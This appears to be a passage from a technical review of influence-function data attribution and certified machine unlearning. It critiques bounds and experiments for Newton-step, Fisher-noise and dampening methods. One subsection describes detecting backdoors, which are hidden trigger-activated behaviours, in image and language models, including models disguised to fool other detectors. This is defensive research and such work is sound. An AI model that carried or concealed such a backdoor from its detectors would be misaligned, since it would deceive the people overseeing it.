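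The settings may affect the sign of a score. For a photograph of a lemon, the Bayesian method scored images of oranges as helpful, while EK-FAC scored them as harmful. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both can be right at different levels of detail, since images of oranges may help a network recognise fruit in general but make it worse at telling lemons from other fruit. Their explanation is plausible, but they have not tested it by varying the settings.

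Which method takes less computation depends on the number of queries and the size of the model. EK-FAC must first estimate and decompose its factors, but it can then reuse them for any number of queries. For a 2.8-billion-weight model, these factors took up 41 GiB of disk space. The Bayesian method doesn't need this preparation, but each draw requires running the network on all the training examples and queries under study. With 400 draws, 47,500 training images and 10,000 test images, that would be 23 million runs.

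EK-FAC was about five times faster than the Bayesian method on the image network. On the largest Pythia models, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain these larger models, so they did not measure accuracy at that scale.

### Does more accurate curvature improve attribution?

Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this on networks small enough for exact computation. They trained fully connected networks on 1,617 images of digits, each 8 × 8 pixels. For each setting, they retrained about 5,000 times, using 50 random seeds on each of 100 random halves of the data. They then compared influence scores from the exact Hessian with scores from a series of cruder matrices, each adding one more approximation.

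More accurate matrices generally gave better datamodeling scores. The exact Hessian did at least as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix, which was followed in order by the Gauss–Newton matrix with separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For networks with eight layers, each cell in the table gives the share of the total increase in approximation error that came from one step down this ranking, then that step's share of the total loss in attribution accuracy. A negative share means that accuracy improved slightly.

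| Approximation added | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton instead of Hessian | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0.04% / 5% |
| Separate layers | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| EK-FAC within each layer | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| K-FAC instead of EK-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

K-FAC's inaccurate eigenvalues account for most of the approximation error in most settings, but for no more than 46% of the lost attribution accuracy in any tabulated setting, including those with other depths and widths. The abstract nevertheless attributes most of both losses to these eigenvalues. The first row shows that a small error in the matrix can reduce attribution accuracy more than a large one.

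The exact Hessian's advantage after ten epochs is unexpected, because negative curvatures are more likely early in training and can reverse the sign of a score, as they do at (½,½). Hong and colleagues argue that the part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix omits can contain useful information. By 1,000 epochs, leaving that part out made little difference, and all the methods gave more similar scores.

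The experiment provides little evidence about the smallest curvatures. Hong and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse that ignores every eigenvalue with an absolute value below 0.0001, because damping would have blurred the differences between the matrices. They did not vary this cut-off or compare it with damping. Their results therefore support measuring the larger curvatures accurately, but do not show that inverting the near-zero ones is worthwhile.

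In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also report that a more accurate inverse can significantly improve attribution. Their method, ASTRA, starts with EK-FAC's estimate of the inverse and corrects it through repeated products with the curvature matrix. This removes K-FAC's structural errors, but the result still depends on γ because ASTRA approximates a damped inverse. According to Kreer and colleagues, the correction takes hundreds of extra steps per query.

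Evidence from language models is more mixed. In *Under the Influence*, K-FAC did best on all four grammatical constructions, while TrackStar, which estimates curvature from compressed gradients, did best on facts. GradSim, which doesn't correct for curvature, was consistently the weakest, so some correction helped. But EK-FAC was not clearly better than K-FAC, although it was in Hong and colleagues' experiments. The study used only one random seed, and it compressed the gradients and scaled them to equal length, which may have hidden EK-FAC's benefit. In Kreer and colleagues' fine-tuning test, the gap between EK-FAC and GradSim was 0.023, far smaller than the standard deviation of either score.

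These results don't yet justify dropping curvature. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian method, which doesn't use a Hessian, matched EK-FAC but did not clearly beat it, and its samples still depend on the curvature of the loss. A more informative comparison would tune γ separately for EK-FAC, ASTRA and the Bayesian method and test all three on the same retrained language models.

### Detecting hidden behaviour

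Keenan and colleagues use Bayesian influence to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger. The method requires the trained weights and a small set of trusted inputs, but not the original training data. It samples weights near the trained ones and records the loss on each trusted input. For a new input, it records the loss of the model's original answer, since the right answer may be unknown. If this loss has a low correlation with the losses on the trusted inputs, the method flags the input as anomalous.

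On a benchmark with seven attacks and four image datasets, the method had an average Defense Effectiveness Rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, it ranked a randomly chosen backdoored input as more suspicious than a clean one at least 98% of the time, even when the models' internal activations had been disguised to defeat other detectors.

In Keenan and colleagues' explanation, a backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should mostly use flat directions, along which changes to the weights have little effect on the trusted loss. The model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ illustrates this. Suppose the trusted inputs are all (1,0) and give a curvature of 99 along w₁ and zero along w₂. An input (1,1) combines the normal feature with a trigger. Its gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that of a trusted input, so GradSim would give them a fairly high similarity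 score. But with γ = 1, the variance of the sampled weights is 100 times as large along w₂ as along w₁, and the correlation between the two losses falls to about 0.1.

Here the large weight on flat directions is useful because the method aims to detect dependence on weights that the trusted data do not constrain. The same mechanism would also flag a harmless input that uses x₂ in a way missing from the trusted set. Keenan and colleagues' preliminary tests show that the method detects both backdoored and unfamiliar images. A low correlation is therefore a reason to inspect an input, and its meaning depends on how well the trusted set covers normal use.

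## Does a Newton step remove training data as certified?

Newton unlearning multiplies a gradient by the inverse Hessian, as an influence function does, but uses the result to change a model that stays in use. For regularized linear models, one to three Newton steps per deletion plus a little noise provably produce a model close to a retrained one. A 2024 extension of the proof to deep networks gives an error bound no better than the one for leaving the model unchanged. The certificates that hold for deep networks rely on noise and further training instead of an inverse Hessian.

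### What the certificate promises

A certificate compares two random procedures. One trains on all the data and then unlearns the forget set. The other never uses the forget set, and typically retrains on the retain set and adds noise. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every set S of possible weights,

Pr(unlearned weights in S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained weights in S) + δ,

and the same holds with the two procedures swapped. Guo and colleagues introduced this definition in 2020, adapting it from differential privacy.

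If δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, any outcome is at most about 11% more likely under one procedure than under the other, so nobody can learn much from the weights about whether the forgotten data were used. With ε = 1, the probabilities can differ by a factor of up to about 2.7. With ε = 100, the permitted factor is about 10⁴³, which rules out almost nothing. A positive δ permits an additional difference in probability, and δ = 1 permits any difference.

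Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual recipe. Estimate the retrained weights, prove that the estimate is at most a distance Δ from them, and add Gaussian noise to every weight with standard deviation

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)).

Two Gaussian distributions with centres Δ apart are hard to distinguish if both are much wider than Δ. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise must be about 4.8 times Δ.

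The recipe works with any valid Δ, however large. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough noise can certify essentially any method, but it may ruin the model. A Newton step is therefore useful only if its Δ is smaller than that of the original weights.

### Why the proof works for strongly convex losses

A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some K > 0 in every direction and at every set of weights. Linear models with a convex loss satisfy this once weight decay is added. In 2021, Sekhari and colleagues proposed a widely used version of the method that takes one Newton step on the retain set and then adds Gaussian noise. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) explicitly states the underlying assumption that the matrix to be inverted is invertible everywhere.

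Strong convexity enters the proof twice. Suppose we delete m examples and keep n. Let G be the largest possible length of one example's gradient, and let M limit how much the Hessian can change per unit of distance. At the original minimum all the gradients add up to zero, so the average gradient on the retain set is at most mG/n. Because the curvature is at least K, the retrained minimum is at most

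D = mG/(nK)

away. A Newton step would reach it exactly if the loss were quadratic. The Hessian changes along the way, so the step can miss by up to

Δ = (M/2K) · D² = M m²G² / (2n²K³).

*Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) gives this formula for the Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues. With G = M = 1, 10 deletions, 10,000 retained examples and K = 0.1, the original weights are at most 0.01 from the retrained ones, and the Newton step reduces this bound to 0.0005. The noise needed for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 falls from 0.048 per weight to 0.0024.

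If K is 0.001 instead, the original weights may be up to 1 away from the retrained ones, but the bound for the Newton step is 500. The bound grows with the inverse cube of the smallest curvature, so a nearly flat direction makes it useless well before the Hessian becomes degenerate. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* uses the same relationship to reduce noise by replacing the worst-case curvature with the curvature on the retain set. If the retain-set curvature is twice as large, the noise falls to an eighth. *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses* (2026) also sharpens the analysis of the Newton step and likewise assumes strong convexity.

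The error of a Newton step depends on which examples are deleted as well as how many. The gradients of m randomly chosen examples partly cancel, so their sum grows roughly as √m. If the examples all belong to one class or one person, their gradients may point in similar directions, and the sum can grow as m. Because the error grows with the square of the distance to the retrained weights, deleting 1,000 such related examples could produce an error about 1,000 times as large as deleting 1,000 random ones. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies this problem and argues that a shift between the original and retained data undermines the approximation behind Newton-based certificates. A certificate that covers every possible forget set has to include enough noise for the one with the largest error.

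### Many deletions in a row

In practice, deletion requests arrive over time, and each update starts from the previous result. Shang and colleagues study how many Newton steps each deletion needs to keep errors from building up. Their analysis covers regularized linear models, such as ridge and logistic regression, in which the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples. The number of steps depends on whether the operator may keep an unpublished, noise-free copy of the weights, and on whether the certificate covers each published model separately or the whole series together. In the table, n is the original number of examples and T is the number of deletions. The noise levels omit constants and logarithms.

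| Weights kept for the next deletion | What the certificate covers | Newton steps per deletion | Noise per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished copy | Each model separately | 1 | 1/√n |
| Unpublished copy | The whole series | 2 | √T/n |
| Published model only | Each model separately | 2 | 1/n |
| Published model only | The whole series | 3 | √T/n |

Without the unpublished copy, each deletion starts from weights that contain the previous round's noise, so it needs an extra step. T can be any fixed fraction of the data below 100%. Shang and colleagues also prove that fewer steps would not be enough in the worst case with the noise and accuracy targets they prescribe.

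One experiment tested the strictest setting on logistic regression with 1,200 examples, 300 weights and 300 deletions. Before the last deletion, the weights were on average about 2.8 away from those of the retrained model, mostly because of earlier noise. One Newton step reduced this distance to 0.12, and further steps reduced it to about 0.00002 before the next noise was added. In a separate test on badly conditioned data, gradient descent needed at least 125 times as many arithmetic operations. Of 3,000 deletions, 14 needed more optimisation after the third Newton step.

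*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for a related class of convex problems. Higher accuracy requires only a logarithmic number of additional Newton steps, and the main part of the computation is small if the deleted portion of the data is small or the original model already predicts it well.

These guarantees do not cover neural networks. Shang and colleagues assume a strongly convex penalty, Gaussian inputs and fewer weights than examples, and leave non-convex models to future work.

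### A bound for deep networks

Without strong convexity, a small deletion no longer guarantees a small D. In the two-weight network, retraining on almost the same data could end at (2,½) instead of (1,1), about 1.1 away. Both networks compute the same function, but the certificate is based on weights, so its noise has to be large enough to mask that distance.

Zhang and colleagues damp the Hessian with a constant γ larger than the absolute value of any of its eigenvalues, which makes it invertible. They also keep the weights within a distance C of zero during training, so the original and retrained weights are at most 2C apart.

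The error of the damped step then has two sources. The Hessian may change between the original and retrained weights, which contributes up to MD²/2, and the damping shortens the step, which contributes up to γD. Dividing by the smallest damped curvature, γ + λ_min, gives

Δ ≤ D(MD/2 + γ)/(γ + λ_min),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian on the retain set. Setting D = 2C gives their theorem:

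Δ ≤ 2C(MC + γ)/(γ + λ_min).

A degenerate Hessian has λ_min ≤ 0, so the denominator is at most γ, while the numerator's second factor is at least γ. The bound is therefore at least 2C. But 2C is also a valid bound for the original weights, since no two points in the ball are farther apart. Under this theorem, the Newton step therefore needs at least as much noise as leaving the original weights unchanged.

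For example, with M = 1, C = 10, γ = 100 and λ_min = −1, the bound is 22.2, compared with 20 for the unchanged model. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each weight must have a standard deviation of about 108 after the Newton step and 97 without it. In the MNIST network with 79,510 weights, the noise vector would have a length of about 30,000, while the vector of trained weights has a length of at most 10.

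Changing the settings doesn't help. Raising γ brings the Newton bound down toward 2C, but only because the step shrinks toward zero. A better estimate of D would lower both bounds, but if λ_min ≤ 0, the Newton bound is never below D. For it to fall below 2C, the smallest curvature would have to exceed MC, which is 10 in this example. The Newton bound also doesn't depend on the size of the forget set. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage for repeated deletions, but it also means deleting one example requires as much noise as deleting thousands.

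Later theorems by Zhang and colleagues cover an approximate inverse and training that stops early, both of which add further positive terms to the bound. The researchers have since corrected one of these terms to a larger value. For a network with a million weights, C = 20 and their assumed curvature limit of 1, the corrected term alone exceeds 2,000 for every γ.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that certificates for non-convex models often assume smooth losses or positive-definite Hessians, and that modern networks may have neither. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps where a unit switches on or off, so no finite M limits the change in its Hessian. ResNet-18, one of the three networks Zhang and colleagues tested, uses ReLU units.

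### The noise in the experiments

Zhang and colleagues measured how γ affects both the bound and the actual distance to a retrained network. They used a CIFAR-10 image classifier with C = 20, so 2C was 40.

| γ | Bound on the distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35,078 | 26.515 |
| 10 | 390 | 26.184 |
| 100 | 78.5 | 26.172 |
| 1,000 | 47.0 | 26.169 |
| 10,000 | 43.8 | 26.169 |

These bounds are too small to include the corrected term, so they appear to predate the correction. Even without it, every bound is at least 40. At γ = 10,000 the Newton step is tiny, so 26.169 should be close to the distance between the original and retrained weights. Steps with less damping ended slightly farther from the retrained weights. In this test, the Newton step did not appear to move the weights toward the retrained ones. Much of the distance may come from the two training runs ending in different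 places.

The main experiments did not use the noise that the theorem requires. Zhang and colleagues first chose a noise level that preserved accuracy, 0.01 for a small MNIST network and 0.001 for two larger networks, and then calculated the certificate. They set M to 1 and λ_min to 0 without measuring them. For the MNIST network they used γ = 1, although they measured a Hessian norm of about 12, so their theorem's condition on γ did not hold. They argue that a smaller γ still gives a valid, larger bound, which holds only if no curvature is below −1.

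Zhang and colleagues report values of ε between 100 and 5,000 for δ between 0.1 and 1, but their settings for the MNIST network imply a much weaker guarantee. With C = 10, the simplest version of the bound is 220, and the noise formula then gives ε ≈ 49,000 at δ = 0.1. However, that formula applies only to ε below 1. The exact condition for Gaussian noise, which they also quote, gives an ε of about 240 million. Better proofs alone would not fix this, because for the CIFAR-10 network even a bound equal to the measured distance of 26 would give an ε of over 300 million with noise of 0.001.

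Even without a useful certificate, the method might still remove data in practice. On the CIFAR-10 forget set, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 88.0% for the original network, 82.7% after retraining and 87.8% after the Newton step. On MNIST and a dataset of house numbers, the score moved more than halfway to the retrained value, but these differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Another test measured how long the unlearned network took to relearn the forget set, which should take longer if no trace of the data remains. The CIFAR-10 network took 25 epochs, compared with 17 for a retrained network and 14 after ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set. This is the best evidence for the method, but it concerns one network and depends on a loss threshold that Zhang and colleagues chose by hand.

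### Letting the step length set the damping

Bui and colleagues' method, which they called CureNewton in 2024, chooses the damping automatically. It adds a cubic term to the local quadratic model of the retain-set loss, so that the step Δ minimises

g·Δ + ½ΔᵀHΔ + (M/6)‖Δ‖³.

If M really limits how fast the Hessian changes, adding the starting loss to this expression gives an upper bound on the true loss at every distance. The quadratic model has no such property. Setting the derivative of the cubic model to zero gives

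(H + γI)Δ = −g, with γ = (M/2)‖Δ‖.

The method therefore takes an ordinary damped Newton step in which γ is proportional to the step's length. Since the length also depends on γ, an algorithm searches for the value of γ at which this proportionality holds.

Suppose the gradient has a component of 0.01 along a direction with zero curvature, and M = 5. Fixed damping of 0.001 gives a step of length 10. With the cubic term, if no other direction contributes, the step length t satisfies (5/2)t² = 0.01, so t is about 0.063 and γ is about 0.16. A gradient component 100 times larger would make this cubic step only 10 times longer.

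Bui and colleagues tested the method on the 20,728-weight FashionMNIST network whose Hessian they had found to be degenerate. They deleted either a random 80% of the training images or one whole class. The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs, as reported in the 2026 version of the work, *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?* (Bui, Lu and colleagues, 2026). SCRUB, which doesn't use a Hessian, trains the network so that its outputs differ from the original network's on the forget set and match them on the retain set.

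| Method | Random 80%: forgotten | Random 80%: retained | Random 80%: test | One class: forgotten | One class: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 88.9% | 88.9% | 87.8% | 86.0% | 89.9% |
| Retraining | 85.4% | 87.4% | 84.9% | 0.0% | 91.2% |
| Pseudo-inverse | 9.7% | 9.8% | 9.5% | 1.4% | 8.9% |
| Damping, γ = 0.001 | 8.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Cubic term | 86.1% | 86.4% | 85.2% | 1.4% | 88.7% |
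| SCRUB | 84.0% | 84.6% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 92.7% |

After the pseudo-inverse and fixed-damping updates, the network did no better than guessing. These updates averaged about 3,709 and 839 in length, respectively, compared with 0.36 for the cubic method. The 2024 version reports these lengths for the random deletion and the 2026 version reports them for the class deletion, so it is unclear which test they describe.

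The comparison shows that γ = 0.001 was far too small for this network, but it doesn't rule out fixed damping. With M = 5 and a step of 0.36, the cubic method's damping was about 0.9, or 900 times the fixed value. The method took only one step in this test, so a user who had set γ to 0.9 by hand would have got practically the same network. The cubic method's advantage is that it finds γ itself, but the value it finds depends on M, which is hard to measure. Bui and colleagues set M to 5, 50, 80 and 400 for their four datasets. They report that the results are robust to this choice, which is plausible because γ along a flat direction grows only with the square root of M.

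The random deletion gives weaker evidence of forgetting than the class deletion. After retraining, accuracy was 2.0 points lower on the forgotten images than on the retained ones. After the cubic step the gap was only 0.3 points, because accuracy had fallen by roughly the same amount on forgotten, retained and test images. A small update that made the network slightly less accurate on all images would have had a similar effect.

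The full method also took about 6,400 seconds, compared with 61 for retraining. A stochastic version, which replaces the inverse with repeated Hessian–vector products on small batches, took 36 seconds and gave slightly better results on the class deletion. Bui and colleagues applied this version to a Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned on invented question-and-answer pairs. After five rounds of deletion, overlap with the correct answers to the forgotten questions had fallen from 0.63 to 0.46, compared with 0.39 for retraining. On retained questions it fell from 0.59 to 0.48, while retraining kept it at 0.57.

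An attack that tries to recognise the forgotten examples still scored 99.9 out of 100 on this model. Bui and colleagues attribute this to differences between the forgotten examples and the test examples used for comparison. Those differences can't be the whole explanation, because the attack scored only 87.8 on a retrained model with the same examples.

In theory, the method is guaranteed to reach weights where the gradient of the retain-set loss is close to zero and its curvature is not strongly negative. This guarantee isn't an (ε, δ) certificate, which the 2024 paper leaves to future work. Low loss on the retain set doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything, since the original model usually has low loss there too.

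### When the model fits every example

*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) raises a basic objection to Newton-step unlearning. A model with more weights than it needs may fit every training example exactly. It then already minimises the loss on the retain set, so by the usual definition it counts as a retrained model before any unlearning. Every example's loss gradient is also zero, so the Newton update is zero whatever the damping, and only the added noise changes the weights.

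The earlier model has output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to forget the input (0,1) and keep (1,0). An update based on the retain set's gradient also left w₂ unchanged in that model. At a perfect fit, with weights (1,1), the forgotten example's gradient is zero too, so an influence-style update can't change w₂ either. Training from zero on only the retained example would give weights (1,0).

Block and colleagues therefore define the target as the simplest model that fits the retain set, for instance the one with the smallest weights. To approach it, they use the gradients of the model's outputs, which don't vanish at a perfect fit. A weight change perpendicular to these gradients on all the retained examples leaves the retained outputs unchanged to first order. Among such changes, they choose the one that makes the weights as small as possible. In the linear model, the output gradient on the retained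 example is (1,0), so only w₂ may change, and shrinking the weights takes it to 0, just as training from zero would give.

For squared error, the parameter directions that leave the retained outputs unchanged are the flat directions of the Gauss–Newton matrix on the retain set. An update computed with the pseudo-inverse never moves along them, so it cannot remove information about the forget set without also changing the retained outputs.

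In a nonlinear network, a long step along such a direction leaves the valley. Suppose the two-weight network is at (2,½) and must keep ab = 1. The permitted direction is proportional to (4,−1), and the smallest weights along it are about (0.24, 0.94), where the output is only 0.22. Block and colleagues can limit this problem with a penalty on the size of the change. With a penalty of nine times the squared step length, the weights move to about (1.82, 0.54) and the output stays at 0.99. Their practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG, alternates between such steps and ordinary training on the retain set, which repairs the small errors. In this example, repeated rounds would lead toward (1,1), the smallest weights with the right output.

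This definition gives unlearning a clear target, but retraining might not reach it. Gradient descent started from (2,½), where the output is already correct, would stay there. The objection is strongest for models that fit their data exactly, and many don't. The FashionMNIST network classified only 89% of its training images correctly, and cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero. But as the fit improves, the loss gradients carry less information about what to remove.

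### Certificates without an inverse

Avoiding the Hessian inverse does not by itself extend a certificate to deep networks. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, criticise earlier Newton methods for relying on convexity and on computationally intensive Hessian operations. Their method computes a correction vector for each training example in advance, so deleting an example only requires adding its vector to the weights. For 60,000 images and a 20,728-weight network, these vectors would take up about 5 gigabytes. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, still list this method among those whose certificates require a convex loss.

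Koloskova and colleagues proposed a certificate for non-convex losses in 2025. As Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe it, the method repeatedly takes a gradient step, adds noise and pulls the weights back into a ball of fixed radius. A theorem gives the number of noisy steps needed to make the result depend little on the starting weights. The model then trains on the retain set without noise. This last stage can't weaken the certificate, because training without the forget set can't restore information about it.

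The method also doesn't require choosing one minimum as the retrained model. Its definition of certified unlearning only requires some reference procedure that uses the retain set alone, so the comparison can be with the same noisy training started from different weights. However, the noise damages the network, and further training has to repair it. One could make Zhang and colleagues' certificate usable in the same way by adding the full noise of about 100 per weight and then training on the retain set, but that would amount to retraining from a very poor starting point.

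Rewind-to-delete, a method from the same year, returns to an earlier point in the original training, trains from there on the retain set and adds noise at the end. Its proof covers non-convex losses but applies only when every training step uses the full dataset.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested whether such guarantees hold in practice. They repeatedly trained a network with a random half of a pool of candidate data, unlearned that half, and then guessed from the result which candidates it had contained. A small ε would make many correct guesses unlikely, so the number of correct guesses gives a lower bound on ε. For a Newton-style method certified only for convex losses, they found that ε was at least 142.5 on a network trained on CIFAR-100 images. This bound was higher than for any tested method without a certificate. When the forget and retain sets contained largely different classes,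 the bound was 10.

The audit assumes δ = 0, so it doesn't formally refute a certificate with a positive δ. But it confirms that a certificate proved for convex losses can't be assumed to hold for a deep network.

Noisy fine-tuning passed the audit, with a lower bound close to zero, but its test was much less demanding. For the Newton method, the auditor guessed among 4,500 single images. For noisy fine-tuning, it guessed among six batches of 750 images, because a single image's influence would have been too weak to detect. Even if the auditor had guessed every batch correctly in all 100 runs, the lower bound would have been only about 3. The audit also gave a value near zero when the method's settings guaranteed only ε = 100,000, so the support for noisy fine-tuning comes from its proof, not from this test.

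## Does Fisher-weighted forgetting erase information?

Fisher-weighted methods weaken or hide what a network learned from the forget set, without computing the weights that retraining would have produced. Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, with the most noise where the retain-set loss is flattest. In theory this can erase all information about the forget set, but the bounds computed for deep networks are too loose to show that it does. Selective synaptic dampening instead shrinks weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. It often makes an image classifier fail on a forgotten class, but its results vary widely between training runs.

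### Bounding what remains

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, compare two distributions of weights. One comes from training on all the data and then scrubbing the weights, and the other from training on the retain set alone and adding similar noise. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average log-ratio of the two probabilities, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Averaged over possible forget sets, this divergence limits how much any computation on the scrubbed weights can reveal about the forget set.

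Nobody can compute this divergence over all possible training runs, so Golatkar and colleagues bound it using pairs of runs with the same random seed. The run on all the data ends at weights w, and the run on the retain set ends at w′. If both then receive Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, the divergence is at most the average of

½ (w − w′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (w − w′).

As in certified Newton unlearning, the noise has to be large compared with the distance between w and w′. If they differ by 0.1 along a single direction, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a bound of 0.5 nats. An observer who saw one set of noisy weights could then guess correctly whether it came from w or w′ up to 69% of the time. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the bound to 0.005 nats and the maximum success rate to 52%, close to chance.

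### How much noise each direction gets

Noise also damages the network. If the retain loss is locally quadratic, noise with standard deviation s along a direction with curvature b raises the loss by ½bs² on average. Suppose that w and w′ differ by a random error with variance σ² in every direction. Each direction then adds σ²/(2s²) to the information bound. With λ as the price of a nat of remaining information, the best noise minimises ½bs² + λσ²/(2s²), which gives

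s = (λσ²)^(1/4) · b^(−1/4).

A direction with 10,000 times less curvature gets ten times as much noise. Substituting s back into the two terms gives a loss increase of ½√(λσ²b) and an information bound of ½σ√(b/λ). Both shrink to zero as b does, so flat directions are an advantage under the quadratic model.

The full method first takes a Newton step on the retain set, then adds noise, which only has to cover the error of that step. For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues found the diagonal of the Fisher too crude for the Newton step, so they only add the noise. It then has to cover the whole distance from the original to the retrained weights. They keep this distance short by pre-training the network on other data, but the method can't remove anything the network learned from those data.

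In the Fisher forgetting experiments, noise proportional to b^(−1/2) worked better than noise proportional to b^(−1/4). Variational forgetting, a second version of the method, chooses the noise covariance Σ to minimise the noisy network's retain loss minus λ log det Σ, a term that rewards noise in every direction. For a quadratic loss, the resulting noise standard deviation is s = √(2λ/b), which also scales as b^(−1/2).

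### When the curvature is zero

At b = 0, both formulas give infinite noise. A single dead ReLU unit in the MNIST network has 795 weights with b = 0. Golatkar and colleagues don't state a cap, but any implementation needs a cap or a damping constant, which sets the noise in the flattest directions.

In the two-weight network at (1,1), the damping constant γ alone determines the result along the flat direction. The table uses the exponent −¼ with λ = 0.0001 and σ = 0.1.

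| γ | Noise (standard deviation) | Information bound | Actual rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.18 | 0.16 nats | 0.0004 |
| 0.00001 | 0.56 | 0.016 nats | 0.04 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 0.005 nats | 0.375 |

Small amounts of noise are almost free, as the quadratic model predicts, but the true damage grows with the fourth power of the noise.

Variational forgetting avoids this problem because it measures the loss of the noisy network. In the two-weight network, it limits the noise to s⁴ = 4λ/3 without a cap. But it sets no limit along a direction that stays flat at every distance, such as w₂ in the model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ when only the input (1,0) remains in the retain set. Unlimited noise on w₂ erases the forgotten input (0,1) without changing the loss on the retain set. It also makes the output random for every other input with nonzero x₂, whereas a model retrained from zero weights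 would ignore x₂.

Golatkar and colleagues plotted the retain loss along the straight line from an original network to a retrained one and found it almost flat. Noise along that line would therefore raise the retain loss very little. But the method adds noise in all directions, and the plot doesn't show how far the quadratic model holds in other directions.

### What the noise achieved in practice

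Golatkar and colleagues pre-trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, trained it further on CIFAR-10 and then tried to remove 100 images of one class. The table gives average error rates over three runs.

| Network | Forgotten images | Retained images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |
| Retrained | 19.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 0.0% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
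| Fisher noise | 23.3% | 8.0% | 19.8% |
| Variational noise | 6.3% | 8.8% | 20.9% |

Fisher noise brought the error on the forgotten images close to that of retraining, but it considerably raised the error on the other images. The upper bound on the remaining information was about 33,400 nats, or 334 per forgotten image. Whether an image was in the training set is a single bit, or 0.7 nats. The true amount of remaining information may be far lower, but the bound is too loose to rule out that an attacker could identify every forgotten image.

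Error rates are weak evidence of erasure. Golatkar and colleagues got 100% error on a whole class by replacing its row in the final layer, which leaves what the earlier layers learned intact. They therefore also measured how many epochs of further training a network needed to relearn the forget set. Networks trained to fail on a class, with random labels or reversed gradients, relearned it quickly. Networks scrubbed with noise took longer, closer to the time a retrained network needed. Slow relearning is better evidence of erasure, but a network with damaged weights may relearn slowly even if traces remain. Timing a retrained network with the same noise added would separate the two explanations.

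The noise can also destroy a network's accuracy on the data it should retain. In *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023) applied Fisher forgetting to a ResNet-18 to make it forget the rocket class of CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the other 99 classes fell to 1.2%, about the level of guessing, compared with 72.8% after retraining. The procedure also took 16 times as long as retraining. In three further tests, accuracy on the retained data was between 5% and 13%. Golatkar and colleagues had kept error on the retained data to 7.6% with a smaller, pre-trained ResNet-18, so the architecture alone probably doesn't explain the collapse, and too much noise is a likelier cause.

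### Shrinking weights instead of adding noise

Foster and colleagues based selective synaptic dampening on the assumption that a network stores memorised examples in specialised weights, so that weakening those weights removes the examples and leaves general knowledge intact. For each weight wᵢ, the method computes the diagonal Fisher entry on the forget set, Fᵢ(forget), and on all the training data, Fᵢ(all). If the ratio Fᵢ(forget)/Fᵢ(all) exceeds a threshold α, the method multiplies the weight by the inverse of that ratio, which users can scale by a constant. With α = 10 and no extra scaling, a weight with a ratio of 20 shrinks to a twentieth of its size, and a weight with a ratio of 9 does not change.

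Foster and colleagues removed the rockets this way by changing 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to 0%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 76.3% to 74.5%.

The method inverts no matrix, and a weight with zero Fisher on both sets stays unchanged. Because the method compares the forget set with all the data instead of with the retain set, the developer can compute Fᵢ(all) once and then discard the data. This comparison also limits the ratio Fᵢ(forget)/Fᵢ(all) to at most 1/p, where p is the forget set's share of the data, because Fᵢ(all) is at least p times Fᵢ(forget). With α = 10, the method therefore can't change any weight if the forget set is a tenth of the data or more.

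### When both Fisher values are tiny

The ratio becomes unreliable when both Fisher values are close to zero. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, with log-odds w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for the right one. The retained inputs, 99% of the data, are all (2,0), and the forgotten inputs are all (1,1). Only w₂ is specific to the forget set. The table shows the method's results on two networks, using α = 10 and the empirical Fisher.

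| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before | (5, 2) | (4, 3) |
| Probability of the right answer, retained | 99.995% | 99.97% |
| Probability of the right answer, forgotten | 99.91% | 99.91% |
| Ratio for w₁ | 50 | 1.8 |
| Ratio for w₂ | 100 | 100 |
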